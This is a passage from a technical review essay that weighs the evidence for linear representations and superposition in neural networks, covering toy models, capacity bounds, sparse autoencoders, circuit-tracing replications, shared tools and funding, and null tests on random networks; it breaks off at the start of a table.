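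The fact that the weekdays lie in a small subspace is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the average activations for seven days always fit into a subspace of at most seven dimensions, however the network arranges them. Two dimensions capture their circular order, which is still notable, but we should compare those two with seven, not with the thousands of dimensions in the whole activation space. A better test is whether the representations add and scale as Olah's definition requires.

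Olah also suggested a way to tell a continuous circle from a set of separate directions. If a model placed "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, that would be some evidence of continuity. Engels and colleagues had seen something similar in Mistral 7B, where "very early" moved a weekday slightly toward the previous day and "very late" moved it toward the next.

*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) examined these shifts more closely in Llama 3.1 8B. Stating a clock time moved a weekday by at most 6.3 degrees, about as much as phrases like "very rainy" did, while neighboring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Nearly all (99.8%) of the variation between hours lay outside the plane of the weekdays.

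They also tested whether the model uses positions between days to represent time of day. They gave it prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the activation for the weekday halfway toward a neighboring day. The predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. Moving the activation equally far along a direction for early and late, outside the weekday plane, changed the prediction by one to two hours. The model therefore appears to have a usable direction for time of day that is separate from the weekday circle.

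Gupta and colleagues designed other experiments to test continuity, but the results also bear on addition and scaling. In sentences like "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation stayed near the line from the center of the circle to one of the days, rather than moving around the circle from one day to the other. It moved inward as the sentence became less certain, which is roughly what one would expect if a shorter vector means a weaker "Monday". They also took about 33,000 excerpts of web text that end in a weekday and replaced the weekday with each of the other six. Changing the preceding text mostly moved all seven days together without changing their arrangement, as it should if the network adds the weekday to the rest of the context.

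These results support seven directions in a shared plane more than a continuous circle, and they fit Olah's definition fairly well. They fit the usual description of superposition less well, because it says directions overlap only slightly, and the directions for neighboring weekdays overlap a great deal. Weekdays are also an easy case for finding separate directions, because there are only seven. Gupta and colleagues leave continuous concepts such as color to future work.

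They also found that the effect of moving an activation around the circle depended on the layer. At layer 2, the model's behavior changed in steps, with little change near each day and rapid change in between. At layer 28, close to the output, it changed more smoothly, as another team had reported earlier in 2026. The two teams could have drawn opposite conclusions about the same circle from correct observations at different layers.

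The concentric shells are a more serious problem for the reply. Róbert Csordás and colleagues (2024) found that small recurrent networks could store different positions in a sequence at different distances from the center. Making such a vector longer changes which position it stands for, so length does not measure intensity and Olah's second condition fails. Transformers may be less prone to this because they repeatedly rescale their activations, which makes length a less reliable way to store information. Braun mentions this rescaling as a possible reason networks rely on directions. The example at least shows that the revised hypothesis can be false of a real network, so it is worth testing.

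Olah argued that most of the existing evidence carries over to the revised hypothesis, because probing and steering results were already about mathematical linearity. This seems right for only part of the evidence. A probe that recognizes Monday does not show what a vector half as long would mean, or whether the network can add Monday to another feature without distorting either. Steering tests addition more directly, but its results vary from one behavior to another. The programs agree most that weighted sums can read many familiar features, which is a weaker claim than the one Olah considers essential.

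## Superposition: what theory, small models and dictionary learning each show

Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so unlike the linear representation hypothesis, it is a claim about how many features there are. A space with 4,000 dimensions has room for only 4,000 directions at right angles to one another, so any further direction must overlap with some of them. The case is strong that a network could cope with this overlap and that small networks learn to do so. It is much weaker for the claim that large language models do so, which is the one interpretability researchers need.

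### Five features in a plane

Suppose a network has to represent five features, A to E, with only two numbers. It can give each feature a direction of length one and space the directions 72 degrees apart, so that they form a pentagon. The overlap between two directions is their dot product, which here is the cosine of the angle between them. The overlap is 0.31 for neighbors and −0.81 for directions 144 degrees apart.

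The table shows the five readings when one or two features are present at strength 1. Each reading is the dot product of the activation with one feature's direction.

| Features present | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| A and B | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.50 | −1.62 | −0.50 |
| A and C | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

In the first row, B and E score 0.31 although they are absent. A network can remove these false readings by subtracting 0.31 from every reading and then applying a *ReLU*, a common step that replaces every negative number with zero. Only A stays above zero, and multiplying its remaining 0.69 by about 1.45 restores it to 1.

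The network makes larger errors when two features are present at once. With A and B, it detects the right features but overstates each as 1.45. With A and C, it misses both and detects B instead. The arrangement is therefore useful only if features seldom occur together. If each feature is present 5% of the time, independently of the others, two or more are present in 2.3% of cases, compared with 81% if each is present half the time.

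Some overlap is unavoidable. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower limit of d(d − m)/m for the total squared overlap among d unit-length directions in m dimensions, counting each pair twice. For five directions in a plane the limit is 7.5, which the pentagon reaches. In larger spaces each overlap can be tiny. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/64, so one feature hardly disturbs the reading of another, although hundreds of features present together might.

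### Earlier work on sparse sums

*Sparse coding* is a method for finding a large dictionary of patterns such that each input is roughly a sum of only a few of them. In 1996 the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field applied it to photographs of natural scenes and obtained patterns much like the edges that cells in the visual cortex respond to. This supports one condition for superposition, that each feature is present in few natural inputs, but it does not test whether an artificial network stores more features than it has dimensions.

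Work on word vectors brought the idea closer to language models. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, argued that the vector for a word with several meanings is roughly a weighted sum of vectors for the separate meanings, which sparse coding can recover. Other researchers tested whether people find sparse versions of word vectors easier to understand. In a word intrusion test, people try to pick out an unrelated word from a group of words that otherwise all score highly on one dimension. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, report that sparse coding raised people's accuracy from 57% to 71% in one study. But a sparse description can be easier to read even if the original vectors contain no more features than dimensions.

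Klindt and colleagues also use the word "superposition" in an older sense, in which a network represents a combination by adding up the representations of its parts. They found that an image network's activations for a picture of an elephant and a picture of a pink ball added up to something close to its activation for a picture of both. This supports the idea that networks combine features by addition. However, features at right angles add in the same way, so the result doesn't show whether features outnumber dimensions, which is the newer sense of superposition. It should not be counted as support for that claim just because both use the same word.

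### Small networks trained to pack features

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that training can produce arrangements like the pentagon. They generated lists x of artificial feature values, most of them zero, and trained a small network to compress each list into fewer numbers and then recover it:

output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The columns of the matrix W are the feature directions. Multiplying x by W gives the compressed activation, multiplying that by Wᵀ takes its dot product with each direction, and b sets the threshold. Training penalizes the squared difference between the output and x, with more weight on features that the experimenters designated as important.

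When a network had two dimensions for five features, the number it represented depended on how rare the features were. When the features were usually present, the network represented only the two most important ones, at right angles. When each was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five in a pentagon. A version without the ReLU never represented more features than it had dimensions. In another experiment, a network with 40 neurons learned to compute the absolute values of 100 rare features, so networks can also compute with features that share neurons.

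In the simplest case, a single dimension stores two features, one as +1 and the other as −1. Shi and colleagues calculate how well different decoders can recover them. If each feature is present 5% of the time, a decoder with a ReLU explains about 95% of the variation in each feature. The best linear probe explains only 50%, however rare the features are. Superposition can therefore make a linear probe fail on a feature that the network represents and can decode. Evidence for superposition and evidence from linear probes do not automatically reinforce each other, even though researchers usually present the superposition and linear representation hypotheses together.

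Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI soon reproduced many of these results. This makes a programming error unlikely, but the researchers repeated the same experiments on the same kind of artificial data. The Redwood researchers also found that replacing the ReLU with other functions considerably changed the conditions under which features share dimensions. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) went further by using a different small network, and reports good agreement on three qualitative findings about when a network ignores a feature, gives it its own dimension or makes it share one.

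In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained networks with 10,000 equally common features, of which 50 were present at a time on average. With few dimensions, the networks represented some features and ignored others, although all were equally useful. As dimensions were added, the networks represented more features, and eventually all of them. Throughout, they represented more features than they had dimensions. The number of dimensions needed to represent all the features grew roughly in proportion to the number present at once, with a logarithmic correction.

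Together, these small networks support what Weisberg called a robust theorem: if there are more useful features than dimensions, the features are rare and the network has a suitable non-linear step, then training tends to pack the features together. But the experimenters chose the features, made them rare and trained the network to recover them. A language model is given no list of features and is trained to predict text. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", particularly for the neat geometric shapes.

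### How many features fit

Mathematicians can study how many features fit in a given number of dimensions without training a model. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, considered m features, at most k of which are present at once. They asked how many dimensions, d, a network needs for linear probes to read every feature with an error below ε, whichever features are present.

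Their proof that a modest number is enough starts by giving each feature a random direction. With enough dimensions, every pair of directions will probably overlap by less than some small number μ, and the number of dimensions this takes is proportional to (log m)/μ². If k features are present, each with a strength of at most 1, the overlaps add up to an error of less than kμ. Choosing μ = ε/k keeps the error below ε, and therefore

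d = constant × k² × log m ÷ ε²

is enough. Using the constants in the proof, about 22,000 dimensions are enough to read a million features to within 0.5 when up to ten are present. A billion features need only about 33,000 dimensions. But if up to twenty of the million can be present, the number rises to about 88,000. The number of features that exist matters much less than the number that occur together.

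Garg and colleagues also proved that no other choice of directions and linear probes can do much better, because the number of dimensions must grow at least as fast as (k²/log k) × log(m/k). Non-linear decoding needs only about k × log(m/k). Garg and colleagues require accurate readings for every combination of k features, and they show that adding a threshold hardly helps meet this requirement. The networks of Guo and colleagues used a simple threshold and needed dimensions roughly in proportion to the number of features present. The two results are compatible because Guo and colleagues measured the average error, so their networks could do badly on rare combinations, as the pentagon does with A and C.

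The proof answers the objection that a layer has too little room for superposition, so it should raise the confidence of anyone who took that objection seriously. It shouldn't change anyone else's estimate of whether language models use superposition, because the proof would be just as valid if no trained network used it.

### Evidence from large models

The most intuitive reason to expect superposition in language models is the number of facts they store. Elhage and colleagues point out that models contain information about people with only a modest public presence, whose names probably make up less than one in a million tokens (the words and word fragments a model processes). A model surely stores more such facts than a layer has dimensions.

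But a network can distinguish more things than it has features. Elhage and colleagues give the example of four shapes in four colors. A network can distinguish all 16 colored shapes with eight features, one for each shape and one for each color, and four on-off neurons have enough combinations to give each colored shape its own code. A language model might similarly represent a little-known person as a combination of a profession, a country, a period and parts of a name. The counting argument makes superposition plausible, but it also depends on the assumption that many of these things have their own directions.

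Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, looked for an effect of superposition on loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Loss falls in a regular way as language models grow. In their small networks, strong superposition made loss fall in inverse proportion to the number of dimensions, m, for a wide range of feature frequencies. In four families of language models, they found that the part of the loss that depends on size falls as 1/m^(0.91 ± 0.04), compared with an exponent of 1 for an exact inverse proportion. If models instead represented only the most common features without overlap, the frequencies of tokens in real text would imply a much slower fall.

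This is a real test, since the exponent could have come out differently, but it covers a narrower claim than the title suggests. Liu and colleagues treated each token as a feature and examined the matrix that turns a model's last activation into a prediction. The matrix stores a vector for each of more than 50,000 tokens in at most a few thousand dimensions, so the vectors must overlap by design. The average squared overlap was close to 1/m, but random vectors in m dimensions would give the same figure. The researchers also had to assume that errors from the rest of the model fall at a similar rate. Their result makes it more likely that overlap between token vectors limits how well models predict. It is only indirect evidence about concepts such as deception in the middle layers, where designers do not specify the number of features.

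Dictionary learning, the approach that includes SAEs, does examine those layers. Elhage and colleagues suggested that if a model stores features in superposition, sparse coding might recover them. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which reports on the features found in Claude 3 Sonnet, says that the small models prompted researchers to try this. Researchers have since extracted millions of directions from language models, many with recognizable meanings. *Representational Capacity* (2026) calls such results "direct empirical evidence for superposition", because the features outnumber the dimensions and their directions are nearly at right angles.

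Both observations are weaker evidence for superposition than they seem. The researcher chooses the size of the dictionary, so it can have more directions than the layer has dimensions whatever the model represents. In *Feature Integration Spaces* (2026), for example, Omar Claflin trained an SAE with 50,000 directions on one layer of a small language model, where activations have only a few thousand dimensions. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are also usually at nearly right angles to each other. Superposition does not require such angles, since Garg and colleagues constructed examples in which the directions of different features are almost parallel and linear probes can still read each feature.

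Klindt and colleagues describe the usual procedure as assuming linear representations, applying sparse coding and then assessing whether the results are interpretable. Only the last step can produce evidence against the assumption. Clear meanings and accurate reconstructions are therefore some evidence for it, but an SAE may also achieve them by splitting one of the network's features into several. For example, an SAE might represent French text with separate directions for French news, recipes and poetry, even if the network uses a single direction for all three. More troublingly, Shi and colleagues report that SAEs whose directions barely move from their random starting points score nearly as well on several common tests as fully trained ones.

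Suppose dictionary learning had a 90% chance of looking this successful if a model used superposition and a 60% chance if it did not. The likelihood ratio would be 1.5, so this success would raise a 20% credence in superposition to only 27%. If the 60% were 10% instead, the credence would rise to 69%. The 60% is only an illustration, but someone who treats this success as strong evidence for superposition needs a reason to think the true figure is low.

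### Neurons that respond to several things

Superposition became popular partly because it explains why so many neurons respond to unrelated things, which neuroscientists call *mixed selectivity*. Elhage and colleagues regarded these neurons as the best check on the results from their small networks. The image network InceptionV1 has more of them in its later layers, where features are probably rarer, as superposition predicts. But researchers already knew about such neurons when they proposed superposition, and there are other ways to explain them.

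Neurons can respond to more than one feature even when the features' directions don't overlap. If a network with two neurons stores two features along directions at right angles to each other but turned 45 degrees from the neurons, both neurons respond to both features. Anyone who looks only at neurons will see mixing, although the network has as many dimensions as features and can read both perfectly.

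Barez and colleagues cite research from 2024 showing that neurons can also become mixed by accident, even when there are enough neurons for every feature. Chance at the start of training is one possible cause. If 20 features each settle on one of 100 neurons at random, there is an 87% chance that at least two features will share a neuron, even though at least 80 neurons remain unused. Training may then strengthen the pairing instead of undoing it.

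Retraining a network from different random starting points can help show whether features share neurons by accident or because there are too few neurons. Accidental pairings should change from one run to the next. In the small networks of Elhage and colleagues, features that never occurred together tended to end up in opposite directions, so pairings that follow such patterns across runs suggest that training arranged them. Adding neurons is another test. Sharing caused by a shortage should disappear once every useful feature can have its own neuron, while accidental sharing continues until neurons vastly outnumber features. This test works well in a small network with known features, but nobody knows how many neurons would be enough in a language model.

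Claflin proposes that some mixed neurons compute relations between features. A neuron that responds to both "late" and "party" might represent something like "fashionable", which neither word means alone. To test the idea, he trained a second component that used combinations of the SAE's features to predict what the SAE had missed. It reduced the error by 23%, but simple weighted sums supplied 95.5% of the correction. Most of the gain therefore did not depend on relations between features, and a larger SAE might have achieved it too.

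### Concepts on curved surfaces

Another rival view is that SAEs find meaningful directions, but that not every direction is a separate feature. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B prompts that varied a single concept, such as age, temperature or color. The activations formed smooth curves and surfaces, which researchers call *concept manifolds*. Colors lay on a bowl-shaped surface, with hue running around it. Moving an activation between two points on a manifold changed the model's output smoothly, which suggests that the model uses the manifold.

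An SAE could represent a surface like this with a few directions that together span all of it, or with many directions that each respond to a small region. Bhalla and colleagues found that in practice SAEs mix the two, with redundant directions for the same region. The number of SAE directions is therefore a poor guide to how crowded a layer is. Suppose a layer with 4,000 dimensions represents 1,000 concepts on curved surfaces, and each surface occupies three dimensions. The concepts need 3,000 dimensions, so they all fit without overlapping. But an SAE that used 20 directions for each concept would have 20,000 features, five times the number of dimensions. With 2,000 such concepts, the surfaces would need 6,000 dimensions and would have to overlap. A layer can therefore have both curved concepts and superposition, and Bhalla and colleagues analyze a model of activations that allows for both.

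Researchers can look at which SAE directions are active together to tell pieces of one surface from separate features. Directions for different regions of a temperature surface should rarely be active on the same word, and directions for neighboring regions should have similar meanings, such as 20 and 25 degrees. Separate features should occur in many more combinations. But some separate features also exclude each other, such as French text and Japanese text, so the order of the meanings matters too. Bhalla and colleagues used joint activity to find groups of directions that belong to one surface, and they report that similarity between the directions themselves is not always enough to find these groups.

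A more direct test of superposition than counting SAE directions would use a set of features that researchers can label independently, with more features than the layer has dimensions. No feature in the set could be a weighted sum of the others, as "weekend" is the sum of "Saturday" and "Sunday". If one decoder could recover all of them accurately on new text, the layer would represent more features than it has dimensions. Superposition also predicts that a linear decoder's false reading for an absent feature should grow with that feature's overlap with the features that are present. In 2022 Elhage and colleagues listed a statistical test for superposition among their open questions.

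## Shared origins, tools and incentives among the programs

The 2022 paper on small networks by Elhage and colleagues also popularized the phrase "linear representation hypothesis". If most later work on linear directions grew out of that paper, agreement among those studies may resemble agreement among climate models that reuse the same code. Researchers can also be linked by using the same dictionaries, studying the same few models or applying to the same funders. There is evidence for all of these links, but nobody seems to have measured how much any of them raises the chance of a shared error.

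### Where the hypothesis came from

Lee and colleagues counted 2 new papers using the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025. They found only three uses before 2022, one of them in a 1976 paper on whether people picture numbers along an imaginary line. They credit Elhage and colleagues with the sharp rise. They also sorted a smaller set of papers by what each does with the hypothesis, placing some in more than one category.

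| Use of the hypothesis | Papers |
|---|---:|
| Assume it to justify a method | 38 |
| Report examples that support it | 11 |
| Discuss its limits critically | 7 |
| Report counterexamples | 6 |
| Assume it to derive a theoretical result | 5 |
| Support it with theory | 4 |
| Test it statistically | 2 |
| Study when it holds | 1 |

Papers that assume the hypothesis support it only indirectly, and that support can be very weak. Suppose a linear method would appear to work 90% of the time if a feature lies along a direction and 80% of the time if it does not. Each success then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.125. Ten such successes, even if fully independent, would have a combined ratio of about 3.2, less than a single test with a ratio of 4. Lee and colleagues add that researchers who never try a non-linear method cannot rule out that it would have worked better.

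However, these counts track a phrase, and researchers studied linear structure before the phrase became popular. Lee and colleagues deliberately left out most of that work. One example is a 2019 study in which John Hewitt and Christopher Manning used a linear probe to recover distances between words in a sentence's syntax tree. They chose a linear probe because a more powerful one might have learned to parse sentences by itself, not because they were trying to show that networks represent syntax linearly. A paper published three years later can't have influenced their result, and they had no stake in the hypothesis their result now supports.

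Hewitt and Manning belonged to a community that *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces to language-processing researchers who were analyzing linguistic structure in neural networks by 2016 and held their first dedicated workshop in 2018. Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" separately, for work on image networks that he and others at OpenAI began publishing in 2020. He wanted to distinguish this work from methods that highlight the pixels most important to a network's output. Members of the OpenAI group then moved to Anthropic and turned to language models in 2021.

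Newcomers to mechanistic interpretability often came from outside language processing, and many worried that advanced AI could threaten human survival. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their work on forums, on chat servers and at invitation-only workshops, and many language-processing researchers did not know about it. Popular beginners' guides often started their reading lists with work from 2021 or 2022. Established researchers complained publicly that the newcomers were reinventing old tools such as probes.

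Reinvention wastes effort, but it helps in judging independence, because people who don't know about an earlier result can't have copied it. They may still share influences with the people who found it first. Both communities inherited the word-vector arithmetic of 2013, which Saphra and Wiegreffe connect to steering vectors and to later mechanistic work that adds and subtracts directions. A researcher who has seen "king" minus "man" plus "woman" may look for directions in a new network without having read the other community's work.

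The separation between the two communities has also weakened. By 2024 many language-processing researchers had adopted the word "mechanistic", and the two groups were appearing at the same events. Saphra and Wiegreffe list eleven works from 2024 that followed up Anthropic's first promising results with SAEs. The date of a study therefore matters when judging its independence. For example, a syntax probe from 2019 and an SAE from 2023 have more distinct origins than two SAE papers from 2025. This judgment rests on a written history, since nobody seems to have measured how much each community relied on the other's results.

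### What an SAE design can find

Programs with different origins may still use the same kind of tool. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue that every SAE design relies on an assumption about how a network arranges concepts, and tends to miss concepts arranged differently.

The assumption comes from the part of the SAE that decides which dictionary entries are active. In the standard design, each entry takes a weighted sum of the activation, adds a constant and applies a ReLU, so the entry is active whenever the total is positive. This divides activation space in two with a flat boundary. A single entry can match a concept exactly only if a flat boundary separates that concept from everything else. JumpReLU, a variant in which the total must exceed a threshold, has the same limitation. TopK keeps only the k strongest entries for each input. It suits concepts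 that lie at different angles from the origin and all need the same number of entries.

To test this, Hindupur and colleagues generated clusters of points in a plane, each representing a concept. A straight line could separate the clusters far from the origin but not those close to it. They scored entries by F1, which combines the share of a concept's examples that an entry responds to with the share of its responses that are correct. The ReLU and JumpReLU designs reached a perfect 1 on a distant cluster but never more than 0.5 on a close one. An entry would score 0.5 if it responded to every example of a concept and to twice as many examples of other things.

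In another experiment, five concepts occupied between 6 and 126 dimensions of a 128-dimensional space. TopK used the same number of entries for every concept, and it captured 80% of the variation in a concept only when k was larger than the number of dimensions that concept occupied. The ReLU designs adjusted the number of entries to the concept.

Hindupur and colleagues then built an SAE called SpaDE, whose entries respond based on how close an activation is to learned points. It scored 1 on both kinds of cluster. In a small language model and an image model, its best entries matched concepts more cleanly than those of the other designs. The researchers do not present SpaDE as the best design for every purpose. It assumes that distance separates concepts, and it can split one concept into overly specialized pieces.

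These results show how two teams using the same design could miss the same concept and agree on an incomplete catalog. They don't show how often this happens in large language models, because the clearest failures occurred on artificial data whose shape the researchers chose. An SAE can still reveal some structure beyond what its design assumes. Engels and colleagues found the circle of weekdays by looking at groups of SAE directions, although no single direction in these groups represents a circle.

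Using several SAE designs can reveal concepts that one design misses, but it is a poor test of the linear representation hypothesis, because all four designs, including SpaDE, rebuild an activation as a weighted sum of directions from a dictionary. If the directions come from the tool and not from the network, changing the rule for activating them will not reveal that.

### Shared dictionaries and code

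Many researchers download a finished SAE instead of training one, so they can share the SAE itself as well as its design. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) covers six models, all with ready-made SAEs from Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) calls Joseph Bloom's SAEs for the model GPT-2 Small the "de-facto reference release". If training gave these SAEs a misleading feature, everyone who uses them gets it too.

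Nobody seems to have counted how many published findings depend on each set of SAEs. Sharing SAEs also has an advantage, because when two groups use the same SAE and reach different conclusions, they know that the SAE is not the reason.

The best-documented case of shared tools is circuit tracing, a method for finding the steps that lead a model to a particular output. Researchers first train *transcoders*, relatives of SAEs that use a few features to predict the output of part of a layer from its input. They then draw an *attribution graph*, a diagram of how the features active on one prompt influence one another and the output. Anthropic had used the method to study its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. In August 2025, Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and other researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind published a joint report on attempts to replicate the work.

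The replications differed usefully in their code and in the models they studied. Participants in a fellowship program run by Anthropic wrote the public library Circuit Tracer. They first applied it to Gemma 2 2B and a one-billion-parameter Llama model, and later to Qwen3 4B. Some of their transcoders came from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection. EleutherAI wrote a separate library, and Goodfire wrote its own code and studied GPT-2. According to Lindsey and colleagues, these efforts reproduced many of the original findings, although the graphs also had gaps and parts that nobody could interpret.

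The groups' reproduction of the findings makes a programming error or a peculiarity of Claude an unlikely explanation for them. It is much weaker evidence against a flaw in the procedure, because every group replaced part of a network with transcoders and traced the influence between the transcoders' features. Lindsey and colleagues report that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structures in a model, which may help explain a disagreement over how models add numbers.

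Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* shows why it helps to compare results with those from a different method. Goodfire trained its own transcoders, with 589,824 features, and rewrote the code for building graphs, but largely followed Anthropic's procedure and displayed the results with Anthropic's software. It chose a task in which GPT-2 has to complete the second date in a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Michael Hanna and colleagues had studied this task in 2023 by examining neurons, and had found some that suppress years earlier than the war's start and promote later ones.

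Goodfire also found features that promote large numbers. But the feature with the strongest influence on one of the likely answers showed no clear dependence on the starting year, and could promote 62 even if the war began in 90. The two methods may really differ in how they describe the network, or the discrepancy may have arisen because Goodfire selected features from a single prompt, whereas Hanna's team combined results from many. Running Anthropic's procedure again would not have revealed the discrepancy. Even here, the groups were not fully separate, since Hanna helped write the joint report's section on the replications.

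### The same few models

Sharkey and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the vast majority of mechanistic interpretability research had been done on only three families of models: convolutional image networks, text models related to BERT, and text models related to GPT. BERT, which Google released in 2018, learns to fill in missing words using the text on both sides, while GPT models predict the next word from the text before it.

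*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 articles on syntax, containing 3,074 results. BERT alone accounted for 30% of the results, and BERT together with its variants for 58%. The chance that two randomly chosen results both concern BERT or one of its variants is therefore about 34%. Only 13% of the studies compared BERT-like models with GPT-like ones.

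Recent work favors different models. *Modelpedia* (2026) used a language model to extract 1,026 findings about AI models from papers at a leading machine-learning conference, mostly from 2025. Among language models, the papers concentrated on the Llama, GPT and Mistral families. Because the findings are not limited to interpretability, they give only a rough idea of which models interpretability researchers use.

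The figures suggest that papers from the same program study the same models more often than papers from different programs do. Many papers on syntax in BERT may amount to only a few independent pieces of evidence about language models in general. But if linguists find a feature in BERT and safety researchers find it in Llama, the feature is unlikely to be a quirk of one model. Both models are transformers, however, so the agreement gives little reason to expect the same result in a network with a different design, such as the small recurrent networks that stored positions as concentric shells.

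Graichen and colleagues also found that only 19% of the studies used interventions. Most findings in *Modelpedia* likewise came from measuring and comparing models without changing anything inside them. Many such studies could therefore share the weakness of detecting information that the model does not use.

### Assumptions that papers leave unstated

Interventions also rest on assumptions. When copying an activation from one run into another changes the model's answer, this reveals how the model normally produces the answer only if the copying did not activate a pathway that is usually inactive. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, call conditions like this *identification assumptions*. They describe a 2024 study in which changing the expected direction altered a model's behavior, but so did activating another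 direction orthogonal to it. The effect alone therefore could not show that the model relied on the expected direction.

If two papers depend on the same unstated assumption, a reader may mistake them for independent confirmations. Lin and Liu examined ten well-known papers to see how often such assumptions go unstated. None had a section setting out its identification assumptions, though six discussed some of them and four stated none explicitly. Two people then assessed 30 papers and found no such section in any of them. Between 19 and 26 of the papers, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements between the two assessors, offered a measure of success, such as effect size, in place of the assumptions needed to interpret it causally.

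The result for the 30 papers is weaker than it sounds, because the assessors saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, and so would have missed any section on assumptions in the main text. They also agreed only 57% of the time on how much a paper disclosed. The smaller audit searched the main texts, but Lin and Liu chose its ten papers deliberately, so we can't infer from it how common the practice is across the field. A paper can also deal with an assumption well without giving it a separate section.

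The differences between methods may be more informative than the totals. Under the stricter way of resolving disagreements, all six SAE papers reported a measure of success instead of stating their assumptions, compared with two of seven papers on copying activations. Lin and Liu suggest that published warnings about copying activations have made researchers who use the method more careful. SAE researchers often assume that a single correct dictionary exists. Patrick Leask and colleagues tested this in 2025 and found that about a third of the features in a larger SAE were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data. Papers that rely on such an assumption without stating it could all be wrong for the same reason, however carefully each team measured its effects.

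### Funding, careers and negative results

Researchers may also share reasons to hope for a certain result. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that charities in the effective altruism movement, which tries to direct money where it does the most good, have given millions in grants for mechanistic interpretability. They also describe MATS, a program that trains newcomers in AI safety research, as a major way for people outside machine learning to enter the field. They argue that money and student interest encouraged language-processing researchers to adopt the "mechanistic" label.

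This is evidence that incentives affect what people work on and what they call it, but it doesn't show that they affect what people find. A funder worried about dangerous AI has good reason to want to know if a method fails, while a team that has raised money to catalog a model's features has reason to hope those features exist. No study seems to have compared findings by source of funding.

Some researchers have also contributed to several organizations' work. Neel Nanda co-wrote some of Anthropic's early reports and later joined Google DeepMind. He also co-wrote the Othello study that found linear directions, contributed to the joint report on circuit tracing, and supervised research through MATS. Papers from different institutions can therefore reflect one person's judgment about which experiments are worth running. Nobody appears to have mapped such connections across the field, so it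 is hard to know how typical his case is.

Selective publication could do more damage. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) write in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that negative results, replications and critiques are scattered among blog posts, chat servers and private messages because they do not fit into ordinary papers. Suppose that ten teams independently test a false claim, that each has a 20% chance of wrongly supporting it, and that only supportive results become papers. The chance that at least two papers will support the claim is then 62%, compared with 4% if only two teams had tested it. Lan and colleagues do not estimate how many results are missing, and no such estimate seems to exist.

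Defenders of the field can reply that researchers also build reputations by refuting popular ideas. The best evidence comes from work on SAEs. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs help detect concepts under difficult conditions. SAEs looked promising for finding misleading patterns and poor-quality data, but simpler methods did about as well. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the two lead authors write that their results had become "substantially more negative" since an earlier post. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* appeared at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, which accepted another critical study, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a year later.

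Google DeepMind's interpretability team also published negative results from its own research. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that SAEs did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in prompts unlike those used for training. The team then gave basic research on SAEs a lower priority. It released these findings informally because it did not consider them a good fit for a paper. This supports Lan and colleagues' complaint about where negative results end up, but also shows that a large laboratory was willing to publicize them.

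Criticism may have changed behavior in the other community too. The review by Graichen and colleagues includes 27 probing studies of BERT-like models from 2022, when an influential critique of probing appeared, and 11 from 2023. The critique may not fully explain the drop, since research on syntax in language models declined overall after 2022.

These examples are strong evidence that incentives do not suppress all unwelcome results. They are weaker evidence of independence, because some of the critics belong to the same network as the people they criticize. Nanda co-authored both the ICML paper on detecting concepts and the Google DeepMind report, and the ICML paper came out of his MATS group. Insiders know a method's weaknesses well, but they may also share assumptions that an outsider would question. In the Google DeepMind comparison, SAEs did worse than linear probes. Both methods assume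 that features can be read along directions, so the result counted against SAEs, a popular tool, without testing that assumption.

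## Whether the findings also appear in random networks

If several programs use the same tool, their agreement may come from the tool rather than the networks they study. Researchers can check this with a null test, which means running the same method on a system known to lack what they are looking for. If the method produces the finding there too, the same result on a real network is weak evidence.

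In a famous null test from 2009, the neuroscientist Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the photographs. The error came from running many tests at once, because a scan divides the brain into thousands of small cubes and the analysis tests each one separately. If each of 50,000 cubes has a 0.1% chance of passing by luck, about 50 will pass even in a dead brain. The remedy is a stricter threshold that accounts for the number of tests.

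*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar but harder problem. Probes, SAEs and other methods have produced plausible explanations even when applied to networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

### Four kinds of failure

The paper separates four ways in which an explanation can go wrong. The examples in the table are simplified.

| What goes wrong | Example | Remedy |
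|---|---|---|
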